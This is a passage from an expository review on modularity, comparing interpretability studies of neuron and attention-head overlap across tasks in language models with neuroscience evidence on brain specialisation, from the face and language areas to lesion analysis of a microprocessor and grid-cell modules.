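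Han, Andreas and colleagues, in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found much stronger signs of modules. They studied six models on 46 tasks in four domains, which they chose to match separate networks in the human brain. For each task, they used attribution patching to pick the top 0.1% of MLP neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 per model. The neurons picked for two tasks overlapped by an average of 12.9% when the tasks were in the same domain and 3.0% when they were in different domains. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains.

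They then ablated the neurons selected for one task and tested the model on another. The replacement values came from the altered prompt of the task being tested. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were in different domains.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
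|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The language neurons come closest to a module, since ablating them considerably reduced performance on other language tasks and had almost no effect elsewhere. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in lost accuracy was not statistically significant. The overall averages mostly reflect formal reasoning, which supplies 190 of the 290 pairs of tasks within a domain. If all four domains counted equally, the average loss within a domain would be about 19 points instead of 25.9.

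Tasks in the same domain often use similar words, so the neurons might reflect a prompt's topic and not the reasoning it requires. Han and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they grouped the tasks by prompt similarity and scored how well the groups matched the four domains, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. The best similarity measure scored 0.39, compared with 0.78 for neuron overlap. Second, they found that tasks in the same domain shared more neurons than their prompts' similarity predicted. This extra sharing was much smaller with the sentence-based measure (a coefficient of 0.14) than with the three word-based measures (0.38 to 0.47), so similarity of meaning probably explains part of the pattern.

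The other control was GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million weights. It was good at the language tasks but failed at reasoning, usually because it ranked the same answer higher for both prompts in a pair. In GPT-2, the method separated language from the rest but barely separated the three kinds of reasoning from each other. This suggests the datasets alone don't create the finer divisions. But the comparison is loose, because the top 0.1% of GPT-2's neurons is only about 37 per task, which makes any overlap hard to measure. A better control would be a large model that could interpret the prompts but couldn't do the reasoning.

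Han and colleagues infer from these results that modularity doesn't require metabolic pressure (the need to save energy), which brains face and language models don't. This follows if the models are modular, though metabolic pressure could still have contributed to modularity in brains. The researchers suggest that the need to avoid interference between tasks may be enough to produce modularity, but they didn't vary interference to test this. The models also learned from text that people wrote, so they are a less independent case than wings, which evolved separately in birds and bats.

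### Why the two comparisons differ

The larger study found less overlap among language tasks than the smaller one did (9.9% versus 15%). The two differed more on tasks of different kinds, which overlapped by 1–5% in the larger study and 11% in the smaller one.

Part of the difference comes from the units compared. An MLP block contains tens of thousands of neurons, so two tasks can share an edge between blocks while depending on different neurons inside them. But finer units don't necessarily divide tasks by domain. When Hanna and colleagues used single entries of each component's output, overlap was low for nearly all pairs of tasks, including pairs of formal tasks.

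The threshold matters at least as much. Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with larger and smaller sets of neurons. The last column of the table gives the overlap expected between two random sets of the same size.

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.03% |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
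| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

With the top 5%, the overlap across domains is close to the 11% that Hanna and colleagues found for edges. Some of the rise occurs because larger sets overlap more by chance. But even the 3.0% overlap at the strict threshold is about 60 times the figure for random sets, so tasks in different domains do share important neurons.

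Finding specialised neurons in the top 0.1% also doesn't show that the whole mechanism for a task is separate. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 0.1% of neurons for one task lowered performance by 18 points on other tasks in its domain and by 2 points on tasks in other domains. Ablating the top 5% lowered it by 43 and 17 points. Much of what a task needs is therefore outside the most selective neurons, and removing more of it seriously harms performance in other domains.

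Minimal pairs can also hide neurons that tasks share. Suppose the two prompts are "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". A neuron that responds to any request for addition is equally active on both, so its score is zero however much the model depends on it. Ablation can't reveal it either, because the replacement value is the same as the original. If translation and arithmetic both depended on a neuron that stayed constant within each pair, neither experiment would detect it. Both studies have this limitation, but it is more severe in the larger one, which scored neurons only at the last token before the answer and so could miss any shared processing of the earlier words.

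The choice of replacement values also affects how necessary the selected neurons look. When Han and colleagues used average values in Qwen2.5-32B instead of values from the altered prompt, the loss within a domain fell from 32.9 to 8.0 points for formal reasoning and from 14.9 to 1.8 for physical reasoning. Losses in other domains were still smaller, at 0.6 points in both cases. The neurons are selective, but the model can do most of these tasks without the information they normally carry.

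The two studies also used different tasks. Eight of the 20 formal-reasoning tasks in the larger study are arithmetic problems that differ only in the operation, the number of terms, and whether the numbers are digits or words. Three of its eight language tasks test whether a word such as "this" or "those" agrees with a noun. Such close variants should raise the average overlap within a domain. The five formal tasks in the smaller study are more varied.

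Model size may contribute, since a larger model has more parts to divide among its tasks. However, there was no clear trend across the six models, which ranged from 24 to 123 billion weights. The overlap across domains was 3.2% in the smallest and 2.9% in the largest. Neither group applied its method to the other's models, so it is hard to separate the effect of size from those of units and thresholds.

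Even within a domain, most of the top neurons differ between tasks. An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks share about 23 of every 100 selected neurons, and the other 77 differ. An average over pairs also doesn't show that any neurons serve every task in a domain. In Thomson's model, similarly, two tests can share half their parts while almost no part contributes to all ten tests. The results are better evidence of families of tasks with related sets of neurons than of four compact modules.

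### Attention heads that two tasks reuse

Some tasks rely on mostly the same important parts of a model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the model had to complete sentences about Mary and John with the right name. In the other, the prompt listed three coloured objects and asked for the colour of one of them. The wording is very different, but both tasks require the model to pick one of several words in the prompt and copy it.

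In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word and late "mover" heads copy the answer. The middle step differs. In the name task, "inhibition" heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, while in the colour task, other heads bring in information about which object the question mentions. Of the 32 heads that were important for either task, 25 were important for both, an overlap of 78%.

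GPT-2 Medium always chose one of the three colours in the question, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Three inhibition heads and one head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to were important in the name task but not in the colour task. When Merullo and colleagues forced these four heads to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This rise is limited evidence, because the experimenters had to know the right answer to choose where the heads should attend. The mover heads' response is better evidence. They attended less to the wrong colours, as their role in the name task predicts, so the same connection between heads seems to work in both tasks.

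Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task because it seemed to need a strategy similar to the name task's, so the 78% overlap isn't typical. A circuit for choosing a later year shared only 3 of its 18 parts with the name circuit. A circuit for naming capital cities shared 4 of its 7 mover heads with the other two tasks but relied on different parts for earlier steps. We would expect this pattern if models reuse general steps, such as copying, within otherwise different mechanisms.

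The same comparison in larger models shows how measuring the overlap in heads can miss a common algorithm. The two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet several of the top heads for the name task in GPT-2 XL also acted as mover heads on the colour task, though they weren't among the most important there. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more possible paths, so two tasks are less likely to depend on exactly the same heads even if they go through similar steps.

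### Sharing among grammatical rules

Grammar is a good place to look for finer divisions because linguists have already sorted its rules into categories. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) tested 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion weights. For each phenomenon, it selected the 1% of residual-stream entries whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, rather than using attribution patching.

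The method selected units consistently, with the sets from two halves of the sentences for one phenomenon sharing 63–95% of their units. When the researchers used only grammatical sentences and labelled half of them "ungrammatical", the sets shared about 1%. This control makes it unlikely that the method just picked units with unusually large activations.

Phenomena that involve agreement had the most units in common. Different types of agreement, such as between a subject and its verb or between a name and "herself", shared 15–23% of their units with each other but only 6–8% with other phenomena. These figures are shares of each set, so 23% corresponds to 13% on the measure used for circuits. No unit in any model was in the sets for all 67 phenomena, which is evidence against a general grammar module, at least one that lines up with single entries of the residual stream.

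Some of the shared units may respond to more than agreement. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced words to change a sentence's meaning while keeping it grammatical, the units they found overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, not far below the 15–23% overlap between different types of agreement. Ablating the units for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units, but the average loss ranged from 0.8 to 20.9 points across models. Because the main ablations tested each set of units on its own phenomenon, they show that the units matter, but not that the shared units have the same function in every type of agreement.

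A model can also use different units for the same grammatical rule in different languages. In one multilingual model, Czech and Serbo-Croatian shared 72% of their units for subject–verb agreement, while Tamil and Breton shared none. Across 57 languages, those with more similar grammar tended to share more of these units.

### One calculation in several formats

A model can use surprisingly different neurons for what a person would call a single ability. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same additions and subtractions in digits and in words, and selected the top 1% of MLP neurons for each format.

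| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 14.5% |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 7.8% |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 6.9% |

For comparison, Han and colleagues found an average overlap of 9.8% between different tasks in one domain at the same threshold. The models and prompts differed, so this is a rough guide, but sums written in Spanish words seem to share fewer neurons with sums written in digits than two tasks in one domain usually share with each other.

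Models with more overlap between digits and English words also did better on sums in English words (a correlation of 0.75 across the 13 models). The answer was almost always wrong when a problem hardly engaged the neurons for digits, and more likely, though not certain, to be right when it did engage them. Low overlap can therefore mean that the model has failed to apply an ability in a new format, rather than that it has a second, equally good mechanism. This is a reason to check accuracy before interpreting overlap, as Han and colleagues did by including only tasks that a model could do reasonably well.

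A stricter threshold makes different abilities look more separate but can make different formats of one ability look more alike. Among tasks in different domains, the highest-ranked neurons were the most specialised and the lower-ranked ones were more widely shared. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found the reverse pattern when it compared arithmetic in symbols, computer code and word problems. All three formats shared a compact core of top-ranked neurons, while lower-ranked neurons were increasingly specific to one format.

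Two tasks can also share parts of a model because they require the same form of answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that attention heads selected on symbolic prompts also affected the model's answers to prompts in ordinary language. But both versions required a yes or no, so the heads might weigh the evidence or only help produce the answer. Changing the form of the answer in one version would help distinguish these possibilities.

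The degree of overlap does not show what procedure the parts carry out, as de Varda and colleagues acknowledge about their own measure. Two formats could use the same neurons for different calculations, or different neurons for the same calculation. Similarly, different heads in GPT-2 XL seem to do the same copying for names and colours.

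## Brains: anatomy, imaging and a test on a known machine

Different attention heads in a language model can do the same copying. Some neuroscientists think that different parts of the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, also do similar computations, and people often cite this as a reason to doubt that the brain has modules.

### Similar tissue and rewired ferrets

The cortex looks much the same everywhere. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that it consists of many copies of one small circuit, a column of cells running from the surface of the cortex to its base. He called these circuits "modules", meaning repeated units rather than parts with different jobs. In *On Intelligence* (2004), Jeff Hawkins took the proposal to mean that every region of the cortex runs the same algorithm. Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* objects that Mountcastle claimed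 only that the regions do a similar kind of processing. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether a standard circuit exists.

Even if Hawkins is right, the brain could have modules. Suppose two regions run the same algorithm, which learns common patterns in its input, but one receives signals from the eyes and the other from the ears. Losing the first would impair sight but not hearing. The regions would share an algorithm but no parts, like the two adders in Csordás and colleagues' networks.

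Experiments on ferrets seem to be better evidence against modules. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT removed the normal input to the auditory part of newborn ferrets' thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex. Nerve fibres from the eyes grew into that part instead, so the auditory cortex received visual signals. *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* reported that this region developed a two-dimensional map of the retina in place of its usual one-dimensional map of sound frequency.

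*Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) compared the rewired region with normal visual cortex, where each neuron responds most strongly to edges at a particular angle and neurons with the same preferred angle sit together. The neurons in the rewired auditory cortex were just as sharply tuned to angle, but their arrangement was less orderly. "Pinwheels", points around which the preferred angles are arranged like spokes, had a density of 1.1 per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in normal visual cortex.

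Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains how the group tested what the animals experienced. The experimenters rewired only one side of each ferret's brain and trained the ferrets to go left when the normal side received a visual signal and right when they heard a sound. When the experimenters sent a visual signal to the rewired side, the ferrets went left, so they treated the signal as a light even though it arrived in what would normally be auditory cortex.

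These experiments show that a region's input strongly influences what the region learns to do, but not that an adult region can do any job. When Sharma and colleagues showed the same kind of visual patterns to two normal ferrets, they detected no response in the auditory cortex. Input also doesn't determine everything, since the rewired region's map still differed from a normal visual one.

Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind*, describe similar early flexibility and later specialisation in people. If a young child has a stroke in the left side of the brain, language can develop on the right with no obvious ill effects. In most adults, damage to the language areas on the left causes aphasia. Artificial networks also start with largely interchangeable neurons. In Dobs and colleagues' image networks, training led some neurons to specialise in faces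 and others in objects.

### Why a map of the brain isn't a map of its functions

Differences in tissue are no more conclusive than similarities. In 1909 Korbinian Brodmann divided the cortex into numbered areas according to how their cells looked under a microscope, and many neuroscientists came to treat such areas as the brain's basic functional units. This works reasonably well for regions that deal directly with the senses or movement, but badly elsewhere, especially in the frontal lobes.

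In *Parallel processing chains span cytoarchitectures to organize association cortex*, Gordon, Rajesh and colleagues (2026) scanned 27 people for long enough to map each brain separately. They looked for places whose activity rose and fell together while the person rested. Much of the cortex contained small patches linked into chains. A chain could run through several kinds of tissue, and patches from different chains could lie within the same anatomical area. The chains matched regions that respond to particular tasks, so they are probably related to function. The chains were absent at birth and appeared during the first year.

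A brain region's location is also an unreliable guide to its function, because the layout varies between people. *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* mapped the frontal lobes of ten people and found that four had large language regions well outside the usual areas. These regions responded to a language task but not to a spatial memory task, while the tissue next to them did the reverse. In the other six people, the same locations showed no preference for language.

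A connectome, or complete wiring diagram, would not be enough to establish whether parts of a brain are specialised. Béna and Goodman showed that clustered wiring doesn't guarantee specialisation. There is also evidence that specialisation can develop without such wiring. Johnston and Fusi (2026), in *When and why modular representations emerge*, found that artificial networks with no anatomical constraints can develop specialised groups of neurons for context-dependent behaviour, provided their input varies along only a few dimensions.

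A diagram of the connections between brain regions also leaves out which types of cell those connections reach. *Cell type-specific connectome predicts distributed working memory activity in the mouse brain* describes a model built from measured connections between regions of the mouse cortex. In the model, which regions kept information in memory depended on which types of cell received the long-range connections and how densely those cells were packed in each region. The graph of network S was similarly incomplete.

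### A region for faces

Neuroscientists could infer little about function from anatomy, so they turned to functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The scanner tracks changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of the brain, called voxels. These changes follow changes in neural activity.

In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun used fMRI to look for a brain region specialised in faces. In 12 of 15 people, they found an area on the underside of the brain that responded more to faces than to common objects. They then tested other explanations in smaller groups. The area responded more to intact faces than to scrambled ones, which suggests that it wasn't just responding to simple visual features. It also responded more to faces than to hands, which is evidence against a general response to body parts. It still responded more to faces when people had to watch for repeated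 pictures, which makes it less likely that faces had just attracted more attention.

James Haxby and colleagues replied in 2001 that the strength of a region's response is only part of the evidence. Suppose three voxels respond to shoes with strengths of 3, 1 and 2, and to bottles with strengths of 1, 3 and 2. The average is 2 in both cases, so the region seems to respond equally to both, but the patterns across the voxels are easy to tell apart.

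Haxby's group showed six people eight kinds of picture, including faces, houses, cats and shoes, and divided each person's scans into two halves. They counted a comparison between categories A and B as correct if

r(A₁, A₂) > r(A₁, B₂),

where r is the correlation between two patterns of activity and the subscripts indicate the half. For example, the pattern for shoes in one half should resemble the pattern for shoes in the other half more than the pattern for bottles. About 96% of the comparisons were correct. The method could still identify a category after the researchers had excluded the voxels that responded to it most, so information about faces was not confined to the face area. The face area also carried some information about things other than faces.

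However, a brain may hold information it doesn't use, as Saha and colleagues' networks did. An experimenter has to interfere with a region to find out whether the brain depends on it. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues passed a current through electrodes over the face area in the brain of a patient being monitored for epilepsy. The patient reported that faces became distorted, while other objects changed little. The result comes from only one patient, but it is better evidence of what the region contributes than either kind of scan.

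Kanwisher and Haxby could both be right. The face area might matter mainly for faces and still respond detectably to shoes. Cars and birds also activate it, which is evidence that it doesn't respond only to faces, but this doesn't show that people need it to recognise a car.

### A network for language

Evelina Fedorenko worked with Kanwisher as a graduate student and, according to *Quanta Magazine's The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language* (2025), wanted to find a language equivalent of the face area. She found a network of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. Fedorenko and colleagues locate it in each person by comparing brain responses to sentences with responses to strings of non-words, a method that AlKhamissi and colleagues later borrowed for language models.

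The language network responds to speech, writing and sign language, and it is active when people produce sentences as well as when they understand them. Its response to language is at least twice as strong as its response to any other material that Fedorenko and colleagues compared, including music, arithmetic and faces. It responds little or not at all to logic puzzles and computer code. Evidence for this specialisation also comes from brain damage, since people with severe aphasia can often still do mathematics and reason about other people's thoughts.

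Evidence from imaging and from brain damage sometimes disagrees. Judging the meaning of pictures activates the language network to some extent, but patients with severe aphasia can still do it. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that some of the network's activity is not essential to the task. Damage to a small part of the network tends to have short-lived effects, which suggests some redundancy, like that of transformer heads that make up for one another.

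The language network can be found in more than one way. Stanford University's *Potential language-specific brain network identified* describes a 2026 analysis of more than 1,900 scans, led by Cory Shain, that detected the network from correlated activity alone. The method worked even when people were resting or doing something unrelated to language, such as a puzzle. But the scans came from Fedorenko's own laboratory, which specialises in language, so it would be useful to repeat the analysis on scans collected for other purposes.

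Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025), in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, call the method circular because it defines the network as whatever responds to language and then reports that the network responds to language. The researchers used separate data for the two steps; using the same data would have been a serious problem. The comparison with non-words also doesn't guarantee a weak response to arithmetic or music. A region that responded to anything meaningful would pass the first test and fail the later ones. An area in the angular gyrus, towards the back of the brain, did roughly that. It responded more strongly to sentences than to non-words, but also responded strongly to meaningful pictures. Fedorenko and colleagues no longer count it as part of the network.

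Drijvers and colleagues also argue that the network appears selective only because researchers average over tens of thousands of voxels and many aspects of language. Fedorenko (2025) answered in online posts that each region contains tens of voxels, and that single voxels also respond strongly to sentences. Fedorenko agreed that many other parts of the brain respond to language, so the disagreement is partly about which of these parts to call "language".

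Drijvers and colleagues imagine cutting the language network out of the brain, putting it in a vat and feeding it text. They think it implausible that the network would understand anything. They are probably right, but that would show only that the network is not sufficient for language. It could still be a module, since a module may need the rest of the brain to supply its input and use its output.

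Other critics, Murphy and Woolnough (2024), object mainly to how Fedorenko and colleagues describe the network, rather than to its existence. In *The language network is topographically diverse and driven by rapid syntactic inferences*, they say that the account relies too much on fMRI and treats the network as monolithic. This criticism deserves attention partly because fMRI tracks blood oxygen, which changes over seconds, while people understand several words a second. Areas that act one after another can therefore look alike in a scan. However, Fedorenko and colleagues also cite recordings from electrodes inside the skull, which likewise found that the same places process word meanings and sentence structure.

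Forkel and Hagoort (2024), in *Redefining language networks*, emphasise that no single area of cortex can account for language, which requires many regions, including some below the cortex, to interact through long fibres. This counts against a single compact "language centre" but not against a module made of several connected areas. Fedorenko and colleagues themselves report that lasting aphasia usually requires damage to several areas and the fibres beneath them.

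### Reuse, and what counts as a function

Michael Anderson's theory of neural reuse, set out in a 2010 article, is a broader challenge. It holds that the brain usually acquires new abilities by putting existing circuits to new uses. His evidence included 1,469 fMRI experiments in eleven areas of psychology, such as vision, emotion, language and mathematics. A typical region of the cortex was active during tasks from nine of the eleven areas. Anderson concluded that different abilities depend on mostly the same regions working together in different combinations. These combinations are somewhat like Wortsman and colleagues' overlapping masks.

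How much reuse this shows depends on the size of the regions and on averaging across people. Suppose a spot handles language in half of all people and arithmetic in the other half. Nobody uses it for both, but in the group average it responds to both at half strength. A large region can also contain separate patches for the two tasks, so it appears to respond to both. These are risks in the frontal lobes, where Fedorenko and colleagues find language areas directly beside areas that respond to many kinds of demanding task. However, the areas that respond to many tasks are good evidence of reuse, since the same patches in the same person respond to arithmetic, logic and memory tasks. The brain evidently can have both specialised and widely shared parts.

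David Pietraszewski and Annie Wertz argue that much of the debate about modularity confuses levels of analysis. One level describes a person, who has knowledge and intentions but controls only part of what happens in the mind. Another describes what each mechanism does with information, and a third describes the physical parts. Fodor's modules belong largely to the first level, because calling them automatic and encapsulated means that a person's intentions and knowledge can't influence how they work. When evolutionary psychologists say that the whole mind consists of modules, they mean that each mechanism has some function, which is a claim at the second level. Fodor could therefore hold that most of the mind isn't modular in his sense without contradicting their claim.

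This explains why the two sides often misunderstood each other, but some questions about modules are still clear. Whether damage to a group of neurons impairs speech but spares arithmetic is a question about physical parts, and experiments can answer it. Fedorenko and colleagues warn against assuming that these parts must match everyday categories such as "language". The language network they study responds no more strongly to a connected passage than to a list of unrelated sentences, so it doesn't seem to handle the structure of a story. They also find no area that handles grammar but not the meanings of words.

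### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Nobody can check these methods' results on a brain against a known right answer. For *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried them on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely. The Apple I used this chip, and the Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Jonas and Kording used a simulation that reproduces the state of every wire and all 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches) in the chip. The "behaviours" they studied were the first ten seconds of the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

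The chip has real modules. Registers store numbers, an arithmetic unit adds them, and a decoder turns each instruction into signals that control the other parts. A good method should find these parts or at least give evidence of them.

**Lesions.** Jonas and Kording damaged one transistor at a time by fixing it in the "on" position, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. About 1,560 of these lesions stopped all three games, and about as many had no effect. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. So roughly a tenth of the transistors whose lesions had any effect seemed necessary for only one game. A neuropsychologist might conclude that the chip has a Donkey Kong transistor and a Space Invaders transistor, which together would form a double dissociation.

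Each transistor helps with a simple operation, such as adding, that any game can use, so none is devoted to a single game. Damage to a shared part can still make only one game fail. Suppose a lesion stops the arithmetic unit from carrying a one out of the lowest four binary digits. The chip still gets 3 + 4 = 7 right, because that sum needs no such carry, but it computes 9 + 8 as 1 instead of 17. If only one of the games has to add 9 and 8 while it starts up, only that game fails. The failure is then due to a difference in the sums the games do, even though they all use the same arithmetic unit.

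**Tuning.** Next, Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a nerve impulse and compared how often it switched with the brightness of the pixel the chip had just displayed. A few transistors switched far more often at particular brightnesses, much as neurons in the visual cortex fire more in response to lines at particular angles. Five that they examined had no direct role in setting the brightness. Their activity was probably related to brightness because both changed between stages of the game.

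A clustering algorithm applied to the wiring of the registers sorted the transistors into several "types". Some made sense, such as one containing the transistors that store a value and another controlling the registers' access to the wires that carry data. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups didn't explain how it computes anything.

Jonas and Kording also tested a method that neuroscientists use to infer connections from activity. By this method, region X counts as influencing region Y if X's past activity improves predictions of Y beyond what Y's own past allows. The method correctly identified the registers' effect on the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. It also indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Two parts can follow the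 same clock or program, so the activity of one can help predict the activity of the other even if neither influences the other.

Other analyses gave true but unhelpful results. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, some of these matched the chip's clock and one matched its switching between reading and writing memory. The average activity of whole regions had rhythms much like a brain's, although on the chip they were by-products of the computation. More data wouldn't have helped, because the simulation already recorded everything.

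Jonas and Kording agree that the differences between a chip and a brain are a reason to be sceptical about generalising from one to the other. Neurons are noisy, have far more inputs than transistors and can often take over from damaged neighbours. The brain also evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip in a few years. But they argue that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, because it is small, free of noise and open to any experiment. They concede that a large brain has much more functional specialisation than the chip, which could make some of the methods work better on brains, though they suspect that neuroscientists overestimate how neatly brain areas divide.

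The comparison with lesions is also weaker because the instructions for Donkey Kong are in a memory outside the processor, so there is no reason for the processor to contain any parts specific to that game. A brain stores most of what it has learned in its own connections, so a region really could specialise in faces. Part of a language model could likewise specialise, because the model stores most of what it has learned in its weights. The experiment therefore shows that selective damage can occur without a specialised part, even when the experimenter tests every component and measures the result without error, but it doesn't show that selective damage is always misleading.

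The choice of tasks was a large part of the problem. Each game mixes many operations, and all three games use most of them. Jonas and Kording say that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation, and that anyone who already knew about adders could have searched for one. For brains and language models, this is a reason to compare tasks that differ in one step rather than broad abilities.

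### Sharp modules from smooth gradients

Even a brain whose tissue changes gradually from place to place can contain parts with sharply different functions. For example, five regions might have the same circuit and differ only in how strongly the neurons within each region excite one another, with strengths of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. A stimulus activates all five, but after it ends, a region stays active only if its strength exceeds 0.55. The first three regions therefore fall silent, while the last two keep firing and so retain a memory of the stimulus.

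*Bifurcation in space* (Wang, Jiang and Pereira-Obilinovic, 2023) proposes a mechanism of this general kind to explain how a cortex built from repeats of one circuit could have functional modules. *Mechanisms of distributed working memory in a large-scale network of macaque neocortex* describes a more realistic model with connected regions, in which a gradual increase in excitation also produces an abrupt transition. If these models are right, modules could develop from the uniform cortex that Mountcastle described.

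Grid cells are the best-studied example. These neurons help animals navigate, and each fires at regularly spaced places as the animal moves around. The cells form modules, each with its own spacing, and the average ratio between successive spacings is about 1.4 to 1.7. The spacing changes in steps even though many properties of the tissue the cells occupy change gradually along its length.

*A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules* (Kang and Balasubramanian, 2019) showed in a model that a smooth change in the distance over which neurons inhibit one another could produce separate modules if neurons along the gradient also excited one another. In 2025 Mikail Khona, Sarthak Chandra and Ila Fiete published a more general principle, peak selection, which combines a smooth gradient with competition between neighbours (MIT News, *How nature organizes itself,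 from brain cells to ecosystems*).

A simplified example shows why the spacing changes abruptly. Suppose local competition allows stable patterns only at spacings of 40, 60 or 90 centimetres, while a property of the cells favours a spacing that rises smoothly from 40 centimetres at one end of the tissue to 90 at the other. At each point, the pattern forms at the allowed spacing closest to the favoured one, so the spacing jumps from 40 to 60 and then to 90.

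| Spacing favoured by the gradient | Spacing that wins |
|---|---|
| 40–50 cm | 40 cm |
| 50–75 cm | 60 cm |
| 75–90 cm | 90 cm |

The smooth gradient produces an outcome with two steps. Stretching the tissue would lengthen each module without adding new ones, and Khona and colleagues' model likewise keeps the same number of modules when the system's size changes.

The model predicts that there may be no gene or cell property that changes abruptly where the spacing does. An anatomist could then examine every cell along the gradient, find no border and wrongly conclude that there are no modules. Conversely, a sharp border in function wouldn't be evidence that genes had laid out two kinds of tissue. The model shows that smooth gradients can produce modules, but not yet that they do so in the brain. Real grid cell modules are also less neatly separated than the simplest version of the model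 suggests. *How does the modular organization of entorhinal grid cells develop?* notes that they overlap considerably along the tissue, so neighbouring cells can belong to different modules. To find out which module a cell belongs to, researchers have to record its activity while the animal moves.
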